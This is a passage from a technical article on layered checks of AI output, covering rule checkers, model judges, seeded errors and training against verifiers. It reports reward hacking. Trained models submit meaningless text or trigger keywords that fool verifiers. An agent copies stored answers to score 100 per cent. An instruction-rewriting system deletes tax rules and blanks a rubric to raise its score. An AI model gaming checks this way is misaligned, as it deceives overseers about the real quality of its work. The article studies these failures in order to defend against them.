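Despite overall rates of 71 and 87 per cent, the rule checker caught no wrong codes, and a majority of judges missed about two thirds of the misreported values. Ghafouri examined 40 cases where a judge accepted a wrong value, and in 9 of them the judge's explanation mentioned the contradiction. Clearer instructions about what counts as an error might therefore raise the catch rate for these values.

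These rates apply only to judges that receive the same evidence. Judges given only the agent's final answer flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. The rule checker's results may also be too favourable, because Ghafouri designed both its rules and the seeded errors. Correct runs had to pass the checker to enter the study, so its false-alarm rate on them was zero by design.

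Planted errors should vary in difficulty and be sparse. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which each scientific paper has 12 planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, spread over three copies so that no copy contains an unusual number of mistakes. The planted errors should also include omissions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges found most of the false findings planted in radiology reports but undercounted missing findings when more than one was missing from a report.

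A layer should get credit only for identifying the planted error. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review hardware designs written as code. One, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74 per cent of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41 per cent. Its other rejections of faulty designs were for vague or mistaken reasons.

Each class also needs enough seeded errors. If a judge catches 35 of 50 misread clauses, its measured catch rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 82 per cent.

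### When seeded errors are easier than real ones

Catch rates from seeded errors will be too high if real errors are harder to detect. Mahmud compared the two on 42 hardware designs, using mutants (copies with one small automatic change) as the seeded errors and faulty designs written by language models as the real ones. The 12 model reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 seeded ones. A mutation may stand out because it changes a single symbol, such as a comparison sign, while a model's mistake is part of code written to look right. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) warns of a similar problem in ordinary software, where planted code may contain obviously machine-generated variable names.

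*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) found that real errors were much harder to catch than planted ones. The system it tested answers questions by querying a database and withholds answers that fail its checks. The system withheld every answer with a planted error that a rule covered, such as a table that does not exist. When catching a planted error depended on a model judge, it withheld between 70 and 90 per cent of the answers. But it withheld only 43.7 per cent of the wrong answers that the answering model produced itself, along with 35.7 per cent of the correct ones.

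According to Venkat and Anjali, the model rarely invents a number. Instead, it chooses the wrong column or definition and then calculates correctly, so most of the rules can't detect the error. Another language model graded the answers, and people checked only ten of its labels, so the percentages are approximate.

Real errors can be easier to locate than planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data-processing systems with ten real incidents. GPT-5 located the cause in 43 per cent of the planted cases and 70 per cent of the real ones, and a smaller model also did better on the real incidents. All three models ranked in the same order on both sets. Planted errors may therefore show which layer is better even when they give the wrong catch rate, although ten incidents and three models are weak evidence for this. Almost all the real incidents were of one type, so the planted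 set did not accurately show which errors were common.

In the contract example, suppose the judge catches 70 per cent of planted misreadings but only 40 per cent of real ones, while the rules catch 5 per cent. From the planted errors, the company would expect 28.5 misread clauses to get past both layers, but 57 would. It can reduce this risk by modelling the planted errors on real ones from its list, and by comparing the judge's catch rate on planted errors with its rate on errors found in random review.

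### Choosing layers by added catch

From here on, we assume that the company's measured catch rates are accurate. The table shows how many errors the rules and the judge catch, and how many both miss if their misses are independent within each class.

| Failure class | Errors | Rules catch | Judge catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | 200 | 190 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 4 |
| Misread clause | 100 | 5 (5%) | 70 (70%) | 28.5 |
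| Outdated instruction | 50 | 0 (0%) | 5 (10%) | 45 |
| Total | 350 | 195 | 195 | 77.5 |

For example, both layers miss $200 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 = 4$ of the impossible values. Each layer alone catches 195 of the 350 errors, so their overall catch rates give no reason to prefer either. Used together, they miss 77.5 errors.

The company could instead add a second judge. If the second judge catches 20 per cent of the 155 errors that the first misses, it adds 31 catches and leaves 124 errors. Adding the rules to the first judge catches 77.5 of the 155, two and a half times as many, and leaves 77.5. If the rules and the judge tend to miss the same errors within a class, more than 77.5 will remain.

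Ghafouri found a similar advantage with medical agents. The rule checker and the majority of judges together caught 97 per cent of the seeded errors. Using six judges instead of the best one raised the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate only from 81 to about 85 percentage points. For every kind of error except misreported values, either the checker or the majority of judges caught every case. The 12 or so errors that both missed must therefore have been misreported values, so another check would help there.

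A model judge's training in a subject is a poor guide to how many errors it will catch that other layers miss, so it is better to measure this directly. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, performed worse than a general model of the same size and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the rule checker caught all nine.

Where a program can test for an error exactly, it should usually do so. In a test reported in *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a deterministic checker found all 553 faults planted in the evidence for research claims. A model judge with the same evidence found 61.8 per cent, and one with a calculator found 57.7 per cent. In one case, a judge accepted 84.75 even though it fell short of the comparison figure, 84.77, by more than the allowed 0.005.

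Errors that get past the existing layers can also reveal a simple rule that is missing. Manoj and colleagues ran automatic checks on their extracted measurements, which rejected or held back 402 of 816 values. They then compared 112 accepted values with a hand-compiled reference and found 30 defective. Simple checks that needed no reference caught 21 of these, mainly by applying known symmetry rules to every class of crystal.

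The table for the contract example shows how much each improvement could achieve at most. A perfect rule for impossible values would remove only four more errors. Raising the judge's catch rate on misread clauses from 70 to 85 per cent would remove about 14. The largest remaining group is the 45 records with outdated payment terms, and for those the company needs people who know about the new terms.

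Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 10,000 documents, chosen at random, and notice 80 per cent of the errors in them. They will find only about two of the 77.5 remaining errors. But they have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 45 outdated records, according to the detection formula for random samples. If they report it, the company can update the instruction and reprocess that supplier's 500 documents, correcting all 45.

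Reading 30 documents from each of the ten suppliers takes the same work and raises the chance of finding an outdated record to 89 per cent, because the outdated records make up 9 per cent of one supplier's documents but less than half a per cent of the whole batch. Both chances hold only if reviewers have the supplier's current terms.

### Order, vetoes and escalation

Running the cheapest layer first saves money only if that layer rejects many outputs. The rules in the example stop about 2 per cent of the documents, so the judge's workload hardly changes. The order of the layers also does not affect which errors get through if every layer receives the same output and any of them can reject it.

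The order of the layers matters when one of them changes the output. If the judge corrects a payment date after the rules have run, the new date needs checking too. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap in software, where one version passes the tests but developers release the next. They recommend tying each approval to the exact version that passed.

A layer has a veto if its rejection alone is enough to stop an output. Suppose three layers each reject 5 per cent of correct outputs and their false alarms are independent. If all three have a veto, the share of correct outputs that at least one rejects is

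$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^3 \approx 14.3\%$$

Of the 9,650 correct records in the example, about 1,376 would fail, nearly four times the number of errors in the whole batch.

Venkat and Anjali found that a veto of this kind was almost useless for detecting wrong answers. It stopped any answer containing a claim the data did not support, even in a side comment. It stopped 30 per cent of answers, and 71.9 per cent of those were correct, compared with 72.9 per cent of all answers.

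They also tested a simpler score based on how often five attempts at a question gave the same result. On 983 questions, this score alone withheld 35.6 per cent of wrong answers and 3.7 per cent of correct ones. Adding vetoes and other limits from separate checks left the share of wrong answers withheld unchanged, but raised the share of correct answers withheld to 8.8 per cent. On another set of questions, the added checks raised the share of wrong answers withheld from 32.9 to 37.3 per cent. Whether a veto is worth its false alarms may therefore depend on the kind of work it checks.

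Requiring several layers to agree before rejecting an output reduces false alarms but misses errors that only one specialised layer can catch. If the rules and the judge both had to flag an error, they would catch only 117.5 of the 350 errors in the example, instead of 272.5. Majority voting also misses errors that only a minority of judges can recognise. In Ghafouri's test, individual judges caught 49 per cent of misreported values on average, but the majority vote caught only 35 per cent.

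Counting independent sources of evidence may work better than counting votes. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors relied on evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 per cent at the same level of safety.

Giving a check a veto makes most sense when its false alarms are rare or a missed error would do severe damage. A payment dated before the contract is almost certainly an error, so the rule in the example can reject the record even if the model judge passes it. The judge's flags are less likely to be right, so a person can review them.

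Suppose the rules raise no false alarms and the judge flags 5 per cent of correct records. Among the records that pass the rules, the judge will flag about 482 correct ones and 77.5 wrong ones. Staff will therefore receive about 560 cases, of which 14 per cent are real errors, and will need about 47 hours to review them at five minutes each. If the company doesn't have that much time, it could escalate only large payments or raise the judge's threshold for flagging a record, though either change would let more errors through.

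*Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) measured such a trade-off in a simulation. Its system separates documents that one side in a lawsuit must hand over from privileged ones that the side may withhold, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. The system separately checks the agent's plan, reasoning and actions. It also uses a form of routing by confidence, sending a document to a lawyer when repeated classifications disagree too much.

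The system wrongly cleared 5.1 per cent of privileged documents for release when it sent 12.4 per cent of all documents to a lawyer. Sending 23.7 per cent reduced that error rate to 3.2 per cent, and sending 47.9 per cent reduced it to 1.7 per cent. The second increase added about twice as much work as the first but prevented fewer mistakes. The documents were synthetic. The researchers did not measure what each check contributed, so the results don't show whether all of the checks are necessary.

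Some systems return a rejected output to the model with the judge's comments. This can make the output worse if the judge lacks the relevant evidence. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, answers met 84 per cent of their requirements before revision. They met 70 per cent after the model revised them using comments from a judge that had not been given the task. The figure rose to 87 per cent when the model was told to revise without any comments, and to 90 per cent when it was given an exact list of the unmet requirements.

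### Estimating what remains

Catch rates from seeded errors give one estimate of how many errors remain, but the estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to catch than seeded ones. Capture–recapture uses real errors instead. The method comes from counting animals, and *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspection.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of records, a second finds 30 in the same records without seeing the first reviewer's results, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40 errors. If that reviewer also finds half of all the errors, the 30 they found must be half of the total, which is therefore about 60. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors found by each reviewer and $m$ found by both, the estimate is

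$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

The two lists contain 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. The same calculation works for a rule layer and a judge, provided people first confirm which flagged outputs are wrong.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers miss the same kind of error. Suppose the records also contain 40 errors caused by an outdated instruction that both reviewers follow. Both will miss those errors, so they will still find 40 and 30 errors with 20 in common, and the formula will still give 60, although the true total is 100. A milder tendency to miss the same errors also lowers the estimate, because it makes the overlap larger than it would be if the reviewers missed errors independently.

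Specialised layers can have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 errors of form and 100 errors of meaning. One layer catches 90 per cent of the errors of form and 10 per cent of the errors of meaning, and the other does the reverse, so each finds 100 errors. If their catches are independent within each class, they share only 18, and the formula gives a total of about 556 instead of 200. Estimating each class separately gives the correct figure, because the layers find 90 and 10 errors with 9 in common, and $90 \times 10 / 9 = 100$.

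Both problems occur in the contract example. The rules and the judge each find 195 errors and share 117.5, which gives an estimated total of about 324 when the true total is 350. Specialisation raises the estimate, but the outdated instruction lowers it by more because the rules catch none of the errors it causes. Estimating each kind of error separately gives the correct totals for impossible values (200) and misread clauses (100). It doesn't work for the outdated instruction, where the lack of overlap would mean dividing by zero.

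Small overlaps also make the result unstable. The rules and the judge share only about 3.5 misread clauses on average. With three shared clauses the estimate would be 117, and with four it would be 88. More reviewers provide more overlaps. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists versions of the method that allow for differences in how hard errors are to find or in how skilled reviewers are. But an error that nobody can detect doesn't appear in any of the counts.

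For such errors, the company needs a random sample of the accepted records and reviewers who have information the other layers lack, such as the supplier's letter about its new terms. The sample also gives an overall error rate for the accepted records, but users who pick out extreme values may find a much higher rate. A search for the best material, for example, starts with the largest values. When Manoj and colleagues planted errors in a set of measurements, 89 per cent of the twenty largest values were errors before cleaning. A manager who sorts the contract records by payment period to find the most generous suppliers may also find mostly misread clauses at the top of the list.

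## When a system is trained against its own checks

Sorting records by an extreme value brings errors to the top of the list, and training a system against a check can favour errors much more strongly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs for each task, a verifier scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The verifier is a deterministic check or model judge whose verdict serves as the reward. Training changes the outputs the verifier receives, so a miss rate measured before training can become badly wrong even if the verifier never changes.

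### How training multiplies accepted errors

Suppose a model solves a hard task correctly in 0.1 per cent of attempts and gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts in another 1 per cent. The verifier rejects the remaining 98.9 per cent, all of them wrong. If training makes every accepted output more likely by the same factor, there will still be ten accepted errors for each correct answer. Once the model produces almost nothing that the verifier rejects, the share of accepted errors is

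$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

The table follows the task through training. The miss rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

| Outputs accepted | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected errors | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (start) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 1% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 45.5% | 50% | 48% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 81.8% | 10% | 89% |
| Nearly 100% | 9.1% | 90.9% | Almost none | Nearly 100% |

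The miss rate rises from 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent because the model stops making the errors that the verifier can catch. Its correct answers rise only from 0.1 to 9 per cent, but its reward makes it look as if it has mastered the task. On an easier task, the model starts with 30 per cent of its answers correct and the same 1 per cent wrong but accepted by the verifier. After training, only about 3 per cent of its answers are wrong. An average over many tasks could therefore hide a very high error rate on the hardest ones.

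The assumption that training raises all accepted outputs equally holds exactly for the best solution to a common training objective, which rewards acceptance but penalises departures from the original model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original probability of output $y$, let $r(y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. The best solution is then

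$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted output gets the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, whether it is correct or not.

Real training adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, so the ratio can change. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the share of errors among accepted outputs grows. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for training against automatic checks.) Let $q$ be that share, and let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions of parameter change that make correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs more likely. The share grows when

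$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so accepted errors can make their own growth more likely. The first term is positive when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more. If it is negative, training may reduce the share of errors.

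In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, the outcome depended on the share of errors among accepted outputs at the start. When errors made up 10 per cent, reward and correctness both rose. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell while reward kept rising. At 50 per cent, correctness fell throughout. In the hard task above, errors make up 91 per cent of accepted outputs from the start, so it may be optimistic to assume an equal increase for all accepted outputs.

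### Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Not every verifier error does this much harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that an error's structure matters more than its frequency.

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, at random in both cases. Wrong outputs then earn an average reward of $\rho^+$ and correct ones earn $1 - \rho^-$. Many training methods compare several outputs for the same task, so what matters is the difference between these averages:

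$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

This is $J$ as before, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. The model learns more slowly when $J$ is small and positive, stops learning when it is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when it is negative.

Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent with accurate rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, so $J$ alone does not predict the result.

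A model can learn to cause an error in a check if the error depends on a feature of the model's output, but not if it is random. Egashira and colleagues altered a verifier so that it accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. After training, the model solved 0.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 85.6 per cent for a model trained without the fault. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

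A verifier with a low error rate can therefore be a worse reward than one with a high error rate, if the model can reliably trigger the rare error. How far this applies outside mathematics is less certain. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Rules and judges as rewards in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rules with model judges, first on fixed sets of answers and then as rewards in training. Each verifier decided whether a model's answer matched the reference answer. The researchers treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct after finding that they agreed closely with human verdicts on 1,000 examples.

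More than 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct. This figure is $1 - q$ at the start of training, so on average few accepted answers were errors that training could reinforce. But the rules rejected 14 per cent of correct answers overall and 22 per cent on the hardest dataset. Such rules may not recognise that 180 minutes equals 3 hours. They also wrongly rejected more answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match.

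To recover those answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a small language model checks only the answers that the rules reject. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with rules alone raised the average to 55.0 per cent, and training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3 per cent. Training with the hybrid took 25.7 per cent longer, but extending the rules-only training did not bring its average up to the hybrid's.

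The hybrid accepts an answer if either layer accepts it. Adding the judge can therefore only reduce false rejections and add misses, whereas adding a layer with a veto can only reduce misses. The researchers saw how serious the judge's misses could become when they fine-tuned it, training it further on examples of checking. Among answers that the rules had rejected, 73 per cent of those the fine-tuned judge accepted were correct, up from 68, and it accepted 62 per cent of the correct ones, up from 49.

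The improved judge was worse as a reward, however. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o found fewer correct answers in samples of the model's work. The model had learned to submit meaningless text that the judge accepted. Before that happened, the model's best average was 55.6 per cent, only slightly better than with rules alone. A test on fixed answers could not have revealed this failure, because the answers came from models that had never trained against this judge.

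Huang and colleagues then tested judges with 13 kinds of manipulated answer. Against a judge that writes out its reasoning, one kind succeeded 77.9 per cent of the time. The main kinds fooled judges trained to return a verdict without any reasoning at most 1.1 per cent of the time. When one of these judges supplied the reward, its assessment stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Such judges may be harder to fool because they write no intermediate text for a manipulated answer to influence.

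The small general model in the successful hybrid also failed some of these tests more than 20 per cent of the time, although the model in training never exploited this weakness. The researchers suspect that the model in training was not capable enough to find it. If so, a verifier that works in one training run may fail when developers use it to train a stronger model.

### Code for exact requirements and a judge for the rest

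Mathematics problems usually have one reference answer, but an instruction such as "write a friendly reply of at most 100 words that mentions the refund" combines different requirements. A program can count the words and find "refund", but deciding whether the reply is friendly takes a judge. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a language model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else, such as style and content.

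They first tested the verifiers on pairs of answers, one of which followed the instruction better. The table shows how often each verifier chose the better answer, as a percentage of pairs, grouped by the kind of requirement the other answer broke. Scores can fall below 50 per cent, presumably because a verifier gets no credit for rating both answers equally.

| Verifier | Exact requirement broken | Requirement of meaning broken | All pairs |
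|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Model judge alone | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Each on its own kind | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

The judge did especially badly on length and keyword requirements, which depend on counting. Combining the layers worked as well as, or slightly better than, the better single layer on each kind of requirement. This supports assigning each kind of error to the layer with the information and skill needed to catch it.

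Using code to check exact requirements and a model judge to check requirements of meaning also worked best as a reward on the main benchmark, IFEval, which tests instruction following. Peng and colleagues trained a model this way on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 requirements each, and its score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 per cent. The score reached 81.7 per cent when the judge checked every requirement, 76.2 per cent when the judge checked only requirements of meaning, and 74.7 per cent with code alone. On another benchmark, CFBench, removing the judge from training lowered the score from 72 to 59 per cent, while removing the code raised it by one point.

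Rewards during training grew more when only the judge supplied them, which would have suggested a different choice. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because a model judge is easier to satisfy or exploit. The combined reward averages the code's score and the judge's score, each 0 or 1, so an answer that fools only the judge still earns half the full reward. Multiplying the two scores would reward only answers that pass both.

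The judge took about 180 seconds to score each batch of answers on eight specialised processors, roughly 80 per cent of the time for each training step. A smaller judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts needed one processor and about 120 seconds, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 per cent on IFEval. The study did not test whether either judge could withstand deliberate manipulation.

### Testing a verifier before training

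Developers can look for exploitable errors in a checker before they start a training run. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong answers automatically and ran each one through two checkers, one with deliberate faults and one with stricter rules. Answers that only the faulty checker accepts show which rule to add.

The faulty checkers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers to arithmetic problems, 87 per cent of the wrong instructions to software tools and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. Ray then added the missing rules one at a time. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the arithmetic checker's wrong acceptances from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the rest. A rule against contradictory answers removed none. Developers can use results like these to decide which repairs to make first.

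The strict checkers accepted none of the generated errors, but they might still accept kinds of error that nobody thought to generate. The test runs in plain Python on an ordinary computer and needs no model. In a further experiment, a simple search program took the place of a model, with the faulty arithmetic checker as its guide. The program earned an average reward of 0.97, but only 15 per cent of its answers were correct by the strict checker's standard.

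Ray also tested existing checkers. One for mathematics accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and a stricter one accepted none but could parse fewer answer formats. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, so the stricter checker's narrower range caused no wrong rejections in this sample, though Ray presents the difference as a trade-off between strictness and coverage. A third checker accepted none of 80 wrong tool instructions because it could not parse any of them, so a developer who looked only at wrong acceptances would have thought it worked perfectly.

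These tests count wrong acceptances, but training also depends on how a verifier ranks outputs. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) studies ranking on a task where a program can calculate the true reward exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The model must name the features responsible for each decision. Because there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can work out which features determine each decision.

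The researchers made seven kinds of flawed verifier and measured how often each selected the worse of two explanations, which they call the selection error. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision had a selection error of 50 per cent, no better than chance. Another, which checked whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, had a selection error of 21 per cent. It could not penalise irrelevant features, because naming all ten is always enough.

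They then trained a model against each verifier for 150 steps while the exact check recorded its true score, which began at 0.731 out of 1. With the exact check as the reward, the true score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With the sufficiency check, the reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, because the model named more and more irrelevant features. The verifier that checked only the decision soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps and its true score ended at 0.714. Training against a language model judge did no measurable harm, and the true score ended at 0.865. The judge had a selection error of 9 per cent and tended to score explanations slightly too low.

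Arunkumar and colleagues related the damage to the selection error $s$ and the share of training steps $u$ in which the outputs received different scores:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage here is the loss in true score compared with training on the exact check. The multiplier $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score outputs too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the same selection error, optimistic verifiers therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones. One likely reason is that an optimistic verifier rewards bad behavior that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly fails to reward good outputs.

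This result only partly replicated. In ten further runs with different software and models, the sufficiency check always did some damage, and in seven of them the damage was clearly more than chance. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Optimistic verifiers were again worse, although the ratio could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5. Developers can therefore use the audit to predict what kind of failure to expect, but not how severe it will be.

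The audit needs no trained model, only 60 example cases and a short trial run to estimate $u$. Those cases must have reliable true scores, which people would have to supply where no program can calculate them.

### Correcting the reward with audits

Moya and colleagues prove that when training receives no information about correctness beyond a verifier's verdicts, developers can't use those verdicts to find wrong outputs the verifier accepted. The record of outputs and verdicts would be the same whether every accepted output was correct or many were wrong. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can be guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs.

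Their remedy is to audit some accepted outputs, which means finding out whether each is really correct. The training program works out which parameter changes would make the audited errors less likely and adds them to its usual update. It first removes any part of the change that would raise or lower the overall acceptance rate. If $p_A$ is the probability of producing one of the audited errors, the added change is

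$$u = -\lambda\, P_\perp \nabla p_A$$

Here $\nabla p_A$ is the direction that increases $p_A$ fastest, $P_\perp$ removes the part that affects acceptance, and $\lambda$ sets the correction's strength. Accepted outputs are either correct or wrong, so if the correction makes accepted errors less likely without changing the acceptance rate, it must make correct outputs more likely.

Moya and colleagues tried this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. When the researchers audited every accepted answer and applied the correction, 97.2 per cent were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted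 answers, 95.2 per cent were correct.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and that the audits cover every accepted error. In the experiment, auditing a quarter of these errors was enough, perhaps because most came from copying the same kind of hint, so correcting some also discouraged the rest. Rare and unrelated errors would probably need more audits. The starting model had also practised on examples that included many correct answers, whereas in the hard task 0.1 per cent of answers were correct.

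The time an audit takes depends on whether a program or a person does it. In the experiment, a program could apply the replacement rules and calculate the right answer. People auditing a quarter of 100,000 accepted outputs at five minutes each would need about 2,080 hours. The correction would also treat any errors they missed as correct outputs.

Gupta and Joshi describe other repairs, several of which need much less human work. The table lists what five of them require and their results.

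| Repair | Cost | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks answers that a rule rejects | 6% more time per training step | Accuracy 2.6 to 2.8 points higher | The small model's own wrong acceptances, which the study does not report |
| Developers examine 16 sample programs per coding task and repair the worst tests | Repair of 18 sets of tests | About half of the wrongly rewarded code removed | Faults in tests that nobody repaired |
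| Developers retrain a judge on known ways to fool it | Finding those weaknesses and retraining | Average wrong acceptances fell from 655 to 42 | New weaknesses, which still worked 9 to 31% of the time |
| An automatic process repairs coding tasks that accept wrong programs | $3.60 in one test | 9 of 11 tasks repaired | Tests written by language models often reject correct programs |
| A trusted check replaces the verifier at every second step | A trusted verdict for half of the training | Prevented a collapse | The model kept producing the feature that triggered the error |

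Most of these repairs address only one kind of error, and researchers have tested few of them on more than one or two models. A company that rechecks rejected answers, for example, gets no protection against wrong answers that its verifier accepts. It would need to know which kind of error its verifier makes before choosing a repair.

### When a program rewrites its own instructions

A system can also learn to exploit a check when developers leave the model unchanged and automatically rewrite its instructions. Wahi used such a system for several months, mostly to review contracts. One model diagnosed failures, another proposed changes to the instructions, and a third graded the proposals. A program then ran a set of test cases and kept the changes that improved the results.

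An early version tested how closely a model judge's ratings of code matched reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The average error was 0.96 points. One proposed change replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, so its answers no longer contained ratings. The scoring program recorded a 3 whenever it couldn't find a rating, and the average error fell to 0.92. The program selected the placeholder rubric as the best version.

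A constant answer can have a lower average error than a real judge when the judge's ratings are scattered or too generous. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, a constant 3 is off by 0.67 points on average, while a judge that rates them 4, 5 and 4 is off by 1.33. But the constant answer gives the best and worst programs the same rating. Treating a missing rating as a failure would have prevented the mistake.

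In another case, the loading fault that had reversed some reviewers' decisions caused a contract to be labeled as compliant with company policy even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the system correctly reported the missing clauses, this counted as a false alarm. The program that rewrote the system's instructions then deleted the rules about tax, which raised the system's score but made it worse at its job.

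Agents that could open files copied stored answers and scored 100 per cent on 47 contract cases. Without file access, and with the stored results deleted, they scored 68.1 per cent, or 32 cases. The effect of copying may be somewhat smaller than this difference, because losing the tools may have caused some of the failures. Wahi reports that four cases in one run without file access failed because the instructions told the agent to open a file.

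His main recommendation is that a judge should not be able to approve a change that a mechanical check has rejected. A program first checks each proposed change against fixed limits, and the grading model reviews only those that pass. If the model approves a change, the program applies it, reruns the test cases and reverses it if the pass rate falls. The fixed checks take almost no compute. In one measured cycle, the models that diagnosed, wrote and graded used about 15,000 tokens, while the test cases used about 45 million.

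The table pairs the main failures Wahi describes with his safeguards. He lists three failures as open because no mechanical check addresses them. Two of these are a judge ranking defects wrongly and a judge rejecting correct reasoning that is expressed in unfamiliar words.

| Failure | Safeguard | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Judge overlooks serious defects in tidy work | Compulsory limits on scores; separate models to argue for and against | Partial, with no measured effect |
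| Judge treats a trivial defect as worse than a serious one | An order of severity in the rubric | Open |
| Judge rejects correct reasoning in unfamiliar words | No mechanical safeguard | Open |
| Judge gives a score and then justifies it | Reasons must come before the score | Exact agreement of only 51.9% |
| New instructions change the output format and break the scoring program | Check that the instructions load and keep the required format | Errors of meaning in the right format |
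| Agent copies stored answers | No access to files; test cases that cannot be passed honestly | An agent could fail those cases deliberately |
| New instructions memorise test cases | Limits on changes; search for copied passages; cases kept out of sight | Most sets of hidden cases are too small |
| Approved change makes results worse | New run of the test cases, then reversal | Faulty labels or a faulty judge |

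The first test case that nobody could pass honestly was included by accident. It required the agent to report a full stop in an ordinary introduction as a serious breach of policy. No sensible analysis would produce that answer, so the agent's perfect score showed that it had copied the answers. Wahi now adds such cases deliberately and investigates any score of 100 per cent. One case per set of tests is enough, and it can reveal copying even if nobody knows how the agent got the answers.

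The hidden cases offer less protection against instructions that raise the judge's pass rate without improving the work. One proposed change was an instruction to begin every explanation with phrases that made the judge more likely to pass it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more accurate at finding defects. The same phrases would probably work on hidden cases, because the same judge grades them. Detecting the problem requires a different judge or a person.

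Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals by the automatic safeguards in roughly 50 rounds of rewriting. Six involved changes that the grading model had approved but that made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This is good evidence for rerunning the test cases instead of relying on the grading model's approval alone. The total of 13 is less clear, because it includes the empty rubric, which he says elsewhere only a human audit caught. Two other rejections happened because the rewriting model could add three examples while the mechanical check allowed only one.

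This is one author's account of his own system. Most of his sets had fewer than 20 cases, he ran each test once, and all the models came from one family. He reports that asking for reasons before the score raised exact agreement with the reference ratings from 23 to 28 of 54 code directories (42.6 to 51.9 per cent), but the original rubric had already matched 25. A model had also supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings. On his largest set, the pass rate on hidden cases rose by 10.5 points, a gain of only two cases out of 19.

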